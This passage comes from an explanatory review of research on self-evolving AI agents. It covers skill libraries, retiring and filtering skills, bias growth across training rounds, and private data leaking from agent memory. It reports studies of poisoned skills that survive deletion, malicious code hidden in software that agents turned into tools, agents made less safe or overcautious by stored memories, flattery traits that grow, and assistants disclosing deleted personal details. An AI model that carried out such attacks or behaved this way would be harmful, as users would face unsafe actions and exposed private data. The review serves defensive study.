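Deleting the bad skills did not remove the skills derived from them. In round 3, for example, the agent stored a flawed skill for resolving conflicts in git, a program that tracks versions of code. In round 4, with that skill in view, it wrote two more, on merging and rebasing. Deleting the first skill left the other two in place, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks. When the researchers removed the bad skills and everything derived from them, the recovery rose to 6.7 points. This required a complete record of what each skill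 was derived from, which existing skill libraries do not keep.

Even with such a record, someone has to decide which skills count as derived. The paper counts any skill written while the original was in context, so if the whole library is in context, every skill from every later round is a descendant. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) adds the missing distinction between items that merely descend from a corrected memory and items that the correction has made wrong. By tracking this difference, its agents stayed close to the best achievable accuracy while redoing 44 to 57% fewer items.

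Shang and colleagues' experiment does not establish that the last 5.6 points are beyond the reach of any clean-up, although they treat them that way. An operator could restore a saved copy of the round 3 library, which had scored 62%, and lose whatever the agent had learned since, but Shang and colleagues did not test this. Some of the missing points may also reflect luck rather than a real loss, because picking the best of five rounds favours a lucky one, as Hu and Tang's work would predict. A difference of 1.7 points is two or three attempts out of 150, so the exact split between recoverable and lost points means little.

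Other work also finds that deleting a bad record often leaves behind what the agent derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which 80% of attacks through poisoned skills survived the deletion of the original poisoned records. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems by deleting, correcting or replacing source items, and between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. Their own system first withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material. It left no stale items in use, provided that its record of which items were derived from which was complete. However, it also left the agent with a smaller memory. On tool-use tasks, it restored only 22% of the items it tried to repair after a deletion, and 45% after a correction.

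Many systems could not run such a clean-up. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that compressing old memories into a summary can destroy the links a clean-up would follow.

### Retiring skills by their results

*The Blind Curator* relies more on later removal. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) define library drift as what happens when a library's skills make an agent perform worse than it would with none. Drift can take the form of stagnation, when skills never reach the agent, or bloat, when the library grows until the agent retrieves the wrong ones. Removing skills too quickly causes a third form, erosion.

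*Ratchet* (2026) describes a remedy, a loop also called Ratchet, and reports a test of it on 100 short programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve reliably. The agent learned from 60 of the problems and was tested on the other 40. Over 100 rounds, the share it solved rose from 0.258 to an average of 0.584 in the last ten rounds. A control that never used its skills gained 0.002. These figures are averages of three runs.

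For each problem, the model chooses one stored skill or none. Unit tests grade the answer. When at least three failures share a pattern, the model writes a skill for avoiding it, and no more than 50 skills can be active at once. After a skill has had 100 uses, the loop calculates

contribution = (successes − failures) ÷ uses

and retires the skill if the result is −0.10 or lower. In other words, a skill goes when its success rate is 45% or less. Over 100 rounds the agent wrote about 152 skills and the loop retired 89.

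This rule compares successes with failures, when the useful comparison is between results with the skill and results without it. A skill that raised success on hard problems from 26% to 44% would have a contribution of −0.12, and the loop would discard it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule measures correlation, not causation. They also give a proof that Ratchet cannot fall far below its no-skill level, but the proof wrongly assumes that the contribution score is an unbiased estimate of the skill's effect. Even if that assumption held, the guaranteed floor with their settings is 0.35 below the no-skill level, which is below zero for an agent that starts at 0.258.

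When the loop could retire skills sooner, after 20 uses, and at a stricter threshold, the library shrank to two skills and the gain disappeared (−0.019). Doubling the limit to 100 skills gave a similar average gain, but results varied much more across the three runs.

Retirement's own contribution is less clear, because none of the eight variants switched it off. Ratchet clearly also depends on filtering skills at retrieval and on care before storing them. When the loop inserted the closest match instead of letting the model decline a skill, the gain fell from 0.328 to 0.077. Without the written guide to what a good skill looks like, the gain was 0.187.

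Ratchet has a fallback that Shang and colleagues' experiment lacked. If the held-out score stays more than 10 points below its best for five rounds in a row, the loop restores the library from the best round. On 150 software-repair tasks, with a more capable agent, the success rate rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. A peak can overstate the improvement because it is the best round's score, and Zhang and colleagues call this result preliminary.

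### Giving credit to the right skill

Ratchet uses one skill at a time, so it is at least clear which skill the agent had. Most agents use several at once. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways results can then be misleading. A useless skill gets credit for successes caused by another skill in the same prompt, and a skill that the agent retrieves mainly for easy tasks looks better than one it retrieves for hard tasks.

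One way to identify harmful skills is to run a randomised experiment. The agent attempts each task several times, and the loop withholds each skill at random from some of the attempts. A skill's value is the agent's success rate with the skill minus its success rate without it, on the same task. The loop removes a skill as harmful only when even an optimistic estimate of that value is below zero. In a simulated household, a small Qwen3 model trained this way succeeded on 78.1% of familiar tasks. The success rate was 61.7% when the loop could only withhold all the skills together, and 71.9% when it never removed any. The method suits reinforcement learning, which already needs repeated attempts, but other loops would have to run extra attempts to use it.

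Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, ran a similar experiment and found that many skills help with some tasks and do harm in others, a problem that removing skills cannot solve. In one case, an agent had to buy a coffee grinder small enough for a kitchen counter, but a rule about checking music playback distracted it and it ignored the size limit. The rule may have been useful for music tasks, so its value depends on when the agent sees it.

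Wang and colleagues filter skills when the agent retrieves them. Their system estimates each skill's effect on 15 development tasks. For a new task, it finds the most similar development tasks and withholds skills that hurt performance on them. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, GPT-5.1 scored 52.5% without skills, 49.9% with an earlier skill-learning method and 66.4% with the new system. The new system also included five hand-written templates, but Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to choosing skills for each task. Estimating the skills' effects takes 180 trial runs and has to be repeated for each model.

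A less demanding approach is to store the conditions of use with each skill. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same kind of simulated household. The agent succeeded 71.9% of the time when it retrieved skills by similarity alone. Fixed checks of the stored conditions raised this to 89.1%, and a judge that rejected clearly unsuitable skills raised it to 95.3%. The study also gives some independent support to Shang and colleagues, since an agent that kept adding skills without revising old ones did worse (68.8%) than one that kept its original library (73.4%).

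### Which filter suits which loop

Retiring a bad skill takes plenty of evidence, which the agent gathers by using the skill. In a programming exercise with unit tests, 100 uses do little harm, but in the shop they could mean 100 unjustified refunds before the loop is allowed to retire the skill. Retirement also needs reliable grades, because false passes can prevent it.

Checking skills before storage is better when using a bad skill even once can do serious harm, or when the agent reads its old skills while writing new ones. It requires enough held-out tasks to detect harm, and those tasks must resemble the real work. Filtering at retrieval makes most sense for a varied workload, where a skill that works for a warranty claim can be wrong for a late parcel.

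*EvoMoSkill* (2026) combines these. A new skill that passes validation becomes an "apprentice", which is used on real tasks while the loop continues to revise it, and then becomes established. If the skill's success rate on a fixed set of tasks stays well below its rate at admission, the loop retires it but keeps the text as a draft for possible revision. In the shop, a new refund rule could have to pass a replay and then apply only to small orders for a while.

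### Harmless experience can still make an agent less safe

The filters so far select items that help with the task. Agents in Zhao and colleagues' study of experience became less safe after learning only from harmless tasks, so an added filter for dangerous content would miss much of the danger.

The researchers read the cases in which a retrieved memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. With GPT-4o on web tasks, half the cases came from ordinary procedures that told the agent how to proceed. Another 45% came from steps that, like lighting a flame, are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. The remaining 5% came from memories that corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet on household tasks, this last group made up 39% of the cases. Some of the measured loss of safety therefore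 comes from the agent getting better at completing harmful tasks.

A memory that says to open a container and then place something in it contains nothing for a content filter to reject. Filtering for success could make the agent less safe, because keeping only memories of completed tasks discards the times the agent rightly refused. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of refusals made agents safer but overcautious. These memories helped even when the agent had also stored successful attempts at harmful tasks.

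Shao and colleagues saw safety decline in self-trained models whose training data contained nothing harmful. More generally, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Besides screening what the agent learns from, an operator therefore has to test the agent itself by giving it harmful requests with its new memories or weights in place.

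### Tools that the agent writes or finds

A tool can be dangerous because of its code or because of how the agent uses it. Shao and colleagues tested both with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one for unpacking archive files. The second called for the same tool in a riskier situation, such as unpacking an archive with a file path designed to make the tool write outside the chosen folder.

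On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool was flawed in 34.5% of all cases, and in the other 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary precaution. Scanning the code before storing it could catch only the flawed tools. The rates of unsafe outcomes ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, which makes its low rate somewhat suspect.

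A sensible tool can fail in a new setting. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

Tools made from outside code were an even bigger problem. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. Qwen3-235B had the highest refusal rate, at 7.28%, while GPT-4o refused 0.27%.

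Shao and colleagues recommend scanning the code of tools that agents write themselves before storing it, and having a judge check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new context. The second step is meant to catch agents misusing sound tools. The researchers have not tested either step.

### Partial remedies

They did test several simpler remedies, each an extra instruction in a prompt, including the earlier one about treating memories as references.

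| Remedy | What they measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat memories as references | Requests for harmful code that succeeded | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Treat memories as references | Harmful shortcuts learned from past feedback | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Assess a project's safety first (Qwen3-235B) | Malicious projects refused | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Assess a project's safety first (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Malicious projects refused | 2.70% | 68.5% |
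| Consider safety when combining answers | Requests for harmful code that succeeded | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instruction about outside projects made the largest difference, and it is worth adding to any agent that installs software. Even with it, the agent still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects, so the operator also needs a sandbox or a list of approved sources. Before relying on the instruction, the operator should check how often it makes the agent reject safe projects.

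The other remedies did not return the agents to their starting rates. The coding agent wrote harmful code for 0.6% of requests before it had any memories. The workflow agent, which combined several answers, had started at 54.4%.

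## Measuring whether biases grow

A filter that stops every harmful lesson can still change the mix of what an agent learns from. Suppose the shop's filter favours conversations with customers who write fluent English, because they read better. No single lesson is wrong, but the agent gets more practice serving those customers than others.

Bias here means a systematic tilt in an agent's outputs, whether for or against a group of people, towards one viewpoint, or towards what the model already tends to say. An agent can inherit a bias from its original model or data and keep it at about the same size, but a bias can also grow from round to round. One correction may be enough for a bias that stays the same size, while a growing one comes back unless the operator changes the loop.

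### How a small preference multiplies

In an example with invented numbers, an agent produces equal amounts of two types of output, A and B. A filter passes 66% of type A and 54% of type B, and in the next round the agent reproduces the mix that the filter kept. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.66 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.22. After five rounds the odds are 1.22⁵ ≈ 2.7 to 1, so the even split has become about 73% to 27%. After ten rounds it is 88% to 12%.

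This result assumes that the agent exactly copies the mix that the filter keeps, the filter's preference stays constant, and nothing else enters the data. If the filter had no preference, exact copying would leave the split at 50:50.

Fresh data from outside weakens the effect. If p is the share of type A, and a fraction h of each round's material is balanced outside data that skips the filter, then

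next p = (1 − h) × 0.66p ÷ [0.66p + 0.54(1 − p)] + h × 0.5

| Outside data in each round | Type A after round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| 20% | 54% | 63% | 66% | 67% |
| 50% | 53% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Outside data limits the tilt but doesn't remove it, and it only helps if it is balanced itself.

An operator can estimate the multiplier before starting the loop by comparing the filter's pass rates for outputs of equal quality. Few people would notice a multiplier of 1.02 in one round, but it turns an even split into 73% to 27% after fifty rounds.

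### Thirty rounds of rewriting skills

Even without a filter, a loop can drift towards what the model already tends to say. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, a November 2026 study, six models rewrote expert-written skills thirty times in a row. In each round, the model received the current text, a one-sentence topic and an instruction to find problems and improve the skill, but no tasks, results or grades. The same model then used the rewritten skills on automatically graded tasks.

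To find each model's prior, meaning what it would write about the topic without the expert's help, the researchers had it write ten skills from the topic alone. They split the expert's skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code, and a judge checked which items appeared in the ten self-written skills. They classed an item that appeared in none of the ten as outside the model's prior.

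After thirty rounds, the models had lost an average of 76.9% of the items outside their prior and 35.5% of the others across three benchmarks. More than half of that 41-point gap was present after the first rewrite. Of the items lost in that rewrite on the main benchmark, only 6% of those outside the prior were back in the skill at the end, compared with 30% of the others.

These figures rely on a judge, so the researchers repeated the labelling on 20 tasks with skills that GPT-5.6-Luna had rewritten. The gap was 49.5 points with the main judge, 51.4 when the same judge repeated the work, 52.5 with GPT-6.1-Sol and 40.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. The exact size of the gap depends on the judge, but all three found one. When the researchers replaced the rewritten skill with an exact copy of the original, neither of the two judges they tested marked any item as lost. To check that ten self-written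 skills were enough, they looked at thirty more by GPT-5.6-Luna, in which items missing from the first ten appeared only 1.1% of the time.

Losing these items lowered the average success rate on the main benchmark from 40.2% to 25.7%. In a smaller test that was closer to the shop, two models rewrote the service policies of an airline and a retailer. GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate fell from 64.0% to 25.6%, and GPT-6.1-Sol's fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the lost items that were outside the prior raised these rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other lost items made almost no difference.

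A model revising the shop's refund policy could therefore drop the unusual rule about imported kettles and keep the general advice about politeness, which it would have followed anyway. A loop that tests each rewrite would probably lose less, but the tests protect only the rules they cover.

### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

Earlier theory suggested that biases would grow in training too. Models trained repeatedly on their own outputs can lose rare content and drift from the original human data, a process called model collapse. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that self-training strengthens a model's prior biases in every generation if the model learns approximately as a Bayesian reasoner would. Recent experiments have produced more mixed results.

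In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on short biographies of people in 28 professions. Then, in each of five rounds, the model wrote new biographies and was trained on them. In one version, it continued from the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so it wrote only about half the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. The researchers also compared continuing to train the same model each round with restarting from an earlier copy.

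Each version of the model was tested on human biographies held out of training, and had to choose the right profession from two options. The gap score below measures how much its success differed between men's and women's biographies, so a lower score is fairer.

| Round | Same model, human openings | Same model, whole biographies | Restarted, human openings | Restarted, whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
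| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

The gap ended higher than it began in all four versions, but the path varied. With restarts and human openings, nearly all the increase came in round 1, which looks more like a bias inherited once than one that keeps growing. When the same model kept training on whole biographies, the gap rose and then fell almost to its starting value. By then the model scored 24.6% on a four-option knowledge test, no better than guessing, so the fall was not a recovery.

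Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual warning signs appear, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. In the first column, the model seemed to get better at predicting text throughout the five rounds, but they measured this on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable. Over the same rounds, the model's knowledge score fell from 42.1% to 32.1%, a drop that an operator would have noticed.

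*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that models' traits usually did not grow over repeated rounds of training. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new version on its predecessor's outputs. When each new version started from the original model and simply learned to imitate those outputs, the trait usually stayed constant or faded. In the experiments with free-form documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also fragile, and in one case it disappeared when the researchers used 26 starting examples instead of 24.

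Training on preferences changed the result. In each round, the model learned to prefer the latest version's answers to the original model's, and its weights carried over to the next round. Traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round mostly stopped the growth. Unlike plain imitation, these preferences always pushed the model in the same direction, as the filter does in the invented example.

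Whether a bias grows also depends on the original human data. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained small models on tweets by US senators for 20 generations, varying the initial mix of left-wing and right-wing tweets. Strong leans in either direction shrank towards neutral, while a moderate left lean grew and a moderate right lean reversed. An operator therefore can't predict which way a bias will drift from the starting lean alone.

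*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound with every new generation of models. The experiments support the narrower claim that biases are likely to grow when a loop keeps favouring the same trait and builds each version directly on the last.

### The few tests on agents

Direct tests on agents are scarce. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It gave six models long-term memory and had each answer 100 questions from a simulated user, with everything stored in memory. In some runs, up to 30% of the questions contained a prejudiced aside, such as a complaint that blamed a setback on a particular group.

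Every 20 questions, the researchers stopped the conversation and gave the agent a fixed set of decisions about matters such as salaries and credit. Within each scenario, only the group changed, while qualifications and background stayed the same. The agent could read its memory during this test but not add to it, so the test didn't affect later results. For each area of bias, the researchers calculated the spread between groups:

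spread = √[average of (group's mean score − overall mean)²]

If three groups received average scores of 70, 66 and 62, the spread would be about 3.3 points. An agent that treated all groups alike would have a spread of zero.

Bias grew most in the larger open models. In tests with one memory system and the highest share of prejudiced questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's average spread rose by 5.65 points over 80 questions, while Claude Haiku 3's rose by 0.72. Bias stayed fairly stable in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Prejudice about one kind of group also seemed to affect decisions about others. Bias rose in 70% of such combinations, though random changes alone would produce a rise in about half of them.

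This is good evidence that memory can accumulate other people's prejudices. It doesn't show that an agent's own successes would make a bias grow, because these agents stored everything and so were not self-evolving.

Other tests involve agents that talk to each other. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), the share of agent communities that leaned right rose over eight rounds for three of four models. For Gemma-3n-E4B, it rose from 75% to 96%. In contrast, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) found in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* that agents with assigned opinions kept them for 20 rounds when they had no input from others. Under discussion, agents running on GPT-4.1 stayed in opposing camps, while those running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned them. An operator who runs several agents together should therefore test the group as well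 as each agent alone. But these experiments measure the effects of discussion, not the effects of lasting updates to an agent.

### Measuring bias round by round

With so little direct evidence, an operator has to measure the loop itself. The shop could do it this way:

1. **Write matched prompts.** Take real complaints and make copies that differ only in the group named or implied, for example by changing the customer's name. For viewpoints, write pairs that ask for the same help with opposing positions. For the model's own habits, list unusual rules from the original policy and check whether each survives.
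2. **Freeze the test.** Fix the prompts and the scoring before the first round, hide them from the proposer, and turn off memory writing while the test runs. If the scoring changes later, rescore the old answers too.
3. **Measure round zero several times.** The differences between repeated runs show how much variation to expect by chance.
4. **Compare each version with both the previous one and round zero.** In the invented example, type A's share never rises by more than 5 points in a round. An alarm set at 6 points a round would stay silent all the way to 88%.
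5. **Report each group separately.** As well as averages, show the results by group and by type of decision.

The last step matters because opposite changes can cancel out. In the biography experiment, the model became relatively better at recognising nurses when they were women and professors when they were men. Averaging the signed differences could have hidden both changes. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports a related problem in simulated conversations, where few personas changed their values much over time, yet the population's overall mix of values still became distorted.

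Small tests can't reliably detect small gaps between groups. If a decision goes each way about half the time, the shop would need roughly 1,600 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. Matched prompts can reduce this number because they give both groups equally difficult cases. Repeating the test in every round for many groups will produce some false alarms, so the shop should confirm a suspicious result with fresh prompts before changing the loop.

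### What the remedies do and what they cost

The reason for mixing in human data is the most obvious, but the best evidence that it helps concerns quality and variety, not social bias. In one of the tweet experiments by Kovač and colleagues, quality and variety barely changed when a model wrote one sixteenth of each generation's new data. The losses grew as the model's share increased and levelled off at about half. Human data also takes effort to collect and has its own biases. In the biography experiment, training on human text alone had already raised the gap score from 10.3 to 13.2.

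Restarting from the original version stops small changes from piling up in the weights, but it requires retraining from an earlier point each time. It worked well for Roe and colleagues but not reliably in the biography experiment, where the biased text still carried over. For skills, the equivalent is to keep the expert's original and protect its unusual rules. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* tested a simple method that leaves the text unchanged, marks the items outside the model's prior and tells the agent to follow them as written. Success rose by 4.8 points on average. The preparation takes 21 model calls per skill.

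Balanced selection applies the filter within each group, for example by keeping the best 60% of type A and the best 60% of type B. In the invented example, this would keep the split at 50:50. The operator has to know which group each output belongs to, and the loop discards good material if one type really is better. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that a bias can grow even under unbiased scoring if a model's biased answers are also its better ones, so a fair judge cannot replace balanced selection. None of the agent experiments above tested balanced selection.

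A panel of different judges can reduce the biases of individual judges, according to earlier work that Wahi cites. But a panel can't remove a bias that its members share, as Arbuzov's formula shows. Models from different companies may have a lot in common. In the skill study, 82% of the items outside one model's prior were also outside another's, compared with 48% expected by chance. Each extra judge also adds a model call for every output, so the operator should first check that the judges' pass rates tilt in different directions.

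Ma and colleagues compared two ways to counter biased memories, a standing instruction to stay neutral and a separate auditor model that labels biased memories before the agent uses them. With one memory system, the instruction reduced the growth of bias by 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude Haiku 3. The auditor reduced it by about 55% for both when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the auditor. A much smaller auditor, Llama 3.2 3B, made little difference with that memory system, and when it was used with another, DeepSeek's bias grew slightly more than with no remedy. Even the better auditor only slowed the growth, so the shop would still need to repeat its frozen test after every round.

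## Keeping private data out of what the agent stores

The prejudiced remarks in Ma and colleagues' memory tests came from users, and users also tell agents where they live, what they earn and which medicines they take. A stored lesson can be accurate, useful and fair and still reveal one of these details to a stranger.

### From one conversation to another customer

Suppose a customer, Mrs Okafor, tells the shop's agent that her kettle is late and that she can't go out after a hip operation. The agent looks up her address and upgrades her to next-day delivery, and she leaves a five-star rating. The whole conversation goes into a log. The proposer then writes a lesson that housebound customers, such as Mrs Okafor of 14 Elm Road, appreciate a free upgrade. The gate accepts the lesson because it is short, new and well rated. When another customer mentions an operation, the agent retrieves the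 lesson and may repeat Mrs Okafor's name and address in its reply.

In later rounds, the proposer might merge this lesson with others into a skill, or copy the address into a tool as sample input. The shop might also train the model on its logs. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) describes this kind of distillation with two formulas:

s = D(T) and y = A(x; s)

A distillation step turns a user's conversations into a skill, which the agent uses to answer new requests. Anything the skill retains from those conversations can affect every later answer. A skill can also reveal more than any single conversation. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark in which skills distilled from a person's private records concentrated sensitive facts and made that person easier to impersonate.

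How completely the shop can remove Mrs Okafor's details depends on how far they have travelled.

| Where the detail is | How to delete it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation log | Delete the record and its backups | Anything the loop has already learned from it |
| Memory | Delete or rewrite the entry | Summaries based on it |
| Skill or tool | Edit the text or code and test it again | Later skills and tools derived from it |
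| Weights | Retrain without the record, from a version that never learned from it | Without retraining, the detail itself |
| A reply to someone else | Not possible | The detail itself |

Someone can find and delete the detail while it is still text, before training starts. Once it is in the model's weights, the shop has to either retrain the model or suppress the detail. Suppressing it means trying to stop the agent from revealing it, for example by blocking replies that contain the address, but the information stays in the weights.

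Such a filter can't catch everything. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), models did routine tasks with 15 facts about a user in their context. A specially designed adversary could sometimes detect better than chance whether a particular fact was in the context, even though the output never mentioned it. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) inferred the content of hidden skills from agents' visible behaviour, though those skills held trade secrets rather than personal data.

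### Tools that bring the wrong privacy rules

A tool can expose private data without containing any. Shao and colleagues describe a tool that left ages and postcodes in medical records. It worked from a fixed list of details that the agent had drawn up for customer records.

Age and postcode together can come close to identifying someone. If a postcode area has 4,000 residents spread evenly over 80 ages, only about 50 of them are the same age. Gender halves that number, and an appointment time might leave only one person. The list was adequate for the customer records, but nobody checked whether it suited the medical ones.

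In another of their cases, the agent first has to create a public link to send a poster and an agenda to everyone registered for an event. It then has to share a draft of the company's internal financial report with the board. Reusing the same tool creates a link that lets anyone open the report. Shao and colleagues wrote these cases by hand to illustrate the risk, so they don't show how often it occurs.

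### How often stored details leak

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, measured leakage from the memory of five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, and chose unusual values that a model was unlikely to guess. They revealed these attributes in ordinary conversations, without asking the assistants to remember anything, and then checked what had been stored. Claude had stored 31% of the attributes and ChatGPT 81%. ChatGPT's memory page showed only 40% of the attributes, so a user relying on it would have missed about half of what ChatGPT had stored.

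The researchers then used the assistants' own controls to delete everything, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often the assistants still answered direct questions about an attribute correctly.

| Assistant | Chat history deleted, saved memory kept | Everything deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

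Replika, a companion app, still answered correctly 13.4% of the time. Gemini revealed some attributes after deletion when the researchers asked in other ways, so all five revealed some deleted data.

These answers went back to the same account, not to other users. The rates are rough because the test used only two invented people and free accounts, and the researchers could not see inside the products to learn why details survived. The assistants also may not be self-evolving in the strict sense, because nothing suggests that they choose memories by a measure of success. Still, the results give operators good reason to test a delete button before promising customers that it works.

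Jarin and colleagues also tested whether private details could reach an outsider. Gemini, the only assistant in their tests that sent emails by itself, disclosed the tested attribute to the recipient 31.9% of the time. Of the 83 attributes, 59 leaked at least once, including a miscarriage and a person's immigration status, although none of them had come up in the current conversation.

Leakage can also grow with use. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) compared agents with and without lasting memory over many sessions. Memory increased leakage in every model by the later sessions, though in one model it first reduced leakage for up to about half the run. A short test could therefore miss the problem. The later increase came from what users said rather than how much they said. In a pilot with eight people, the agent inferred more new attributes about every participant when its memory was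 on, even though they had been told not to state any.

None of these studies trained a model on its own interaction records and then measured how often it reproduced them. A shop that trains on live conversations therefore can't get a leakage rate from these studies and would have to test each new version itself.

### Collecting less and redacting the rest

A private detail is safest if the loop never receives it. The shop's agent needs an address to arrange a delivery, but the proposer doesn't need the address to write a lesson about late parcels. *FederatedSkill* (2026) applies this idea across many users. Each user's agent learns from its own records and uploads only a list of skills to add, edit or delete, so the raw records stay with the user. A skill can still contain a private detail, so the system also checks each upload for names and planted test data, according to *Privacy Protection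 in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*.

Agents also collect data they don't need. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) left files with invented personal details in the folders where agents did coding and spreadsheet tasks. The tasks did not require these files, but agents without memory opened one in 8% of attempts, and agents with one version of the researchers' memory system did so in 26%. It is unclear why memory made the agents open the files more often, but removing unrelated files before a task would prevent this.

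Redaction replaces private details before the agent stores them. For example, "Mrs Okafor of 14 Elm Road" becomes "a customer recovering from surgery". Shao and colleagues recommend automatic redaction and keeping only essential data, but did not test either.

A redactor that looks only for names and numbers misses many other private details. Jarin and colleagues pasted text containing personal details and the word "remember" into AI assistants, as a user might when asking for help with an email. On average, the assistants saved only 30% of identifiers such as phone numbers, but ChatGPT saved 98% of financial details and Gemini saved every sensitive life event.

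The redactor must also cover every route into storage. When Lin and colleagues tested Hermes, the security scanner stopped only one of 40 attacks on the route the agent uses to store its own changes. The test used attacks rather than accidental disclosures, but a redactor would miss either on a route it didn't cover.

Redaction makes the agent less useful. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, memory raised both leakage and the quality of answers. Filtering lowered both, and a stricter filter lowered quality further. For the shop, the loss in quality should be small when redacting lessons meant for everyone, since the next customer doesn't need Mrs Okafor's medical history. It would be larger when redacting her own file, where a note that she can't collect parcels saves her from explaining it again.

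### Separate stores for each user and purpose

If every customer had a separate store, Mrs Okafor's details could not reach anyone else through memory, but the agent could not use what it learned from her to help others. Wang and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both. Their system, MIXUA, decides for each lesson e who may read it, under the rule

audience(e) ⊆ useful(e) ∩ safe(e)

A lesson may be shared only with people for whom it is both useful and safe. MIXUA splits each record into a reusable part and a protected part, then gives each part to a separate writer. The writer that sees the protected part can save only to that user's own stores, so it cannot share private data with other users by mistake. Privacy still depends on a language model splitting the record correctly.

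Wang and colleagues tested this with five invented users and seven agents over three rounds. They stated each user's preferences for document layout only in the first round, then checked whether the agents still followed them. Here are the results for the last two rounds.

| Memory | Gain in tasks passed, compared with no memory | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store for each user with each agent | 4.3 points | 80% |
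| Separate store for each user | 8.8 points | 37% |
| One store shared by everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
| MIXUA | 15.3 points | 90% |

Strict separation by user therefore lost almost half of MIXUA's gain. Sharing also did not require private data. When the researchers gave agents the wrong user's memories, the agents passed as many tasks as before but followed far fewer preferences.

Three of MIXUA's four versions never put a planted private fact where another user could read it, in about 18,000 checks each. The fourth did so four times, or in about 0.02% of checks. These results are encouraging, but they overstate how well the system protects private facts. Agents opened a planted file in at most 26% of attempts, so many checks looked for facts the agents had never read. The researchers also searched for exact wording and used a model to look for paraphrases in only a fifth of the checks,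 so they may have missed some reworded facts. Layout preferences, which are less sensitive, turned up in another user's memory in 0.9 to 4.8% of checks.

Separating data by purpose was harder. Some users asked for the details of a piece of work to stay with one agent. Those details reached the user's other agents in 95% of tasks without a store specific to that user and agent, and still did in 22% with one.

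Each task cost about $0.30 without memory and $3.35 with this version of MIXUA, not counting the model calls that split the records. MIXUA also has no store for groups, so a secret shared within one family or company fits neither a single user's store nor the store shared by all users.

### Expiry dates and tool permissions

An expiry date limits how much a leak can expose. If the shop records 200 conversations a day and deletes each after 30 days, it holds about 6,000 at a time, rather than the 73,000 it would accumulate in a year without deletion. A lesson should expire no later than the records behind it, unless someone has checked that it contains nothing personal. Otherwise Mrs Okafor's address could remain in the skill after the conversation is deleted. Expiry dates also make the agent forget rare but useful cases, such as a returns problem that occurs only at Christmas. None of the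 studies above measures how much expiry dates reduce leakage or usefulness.

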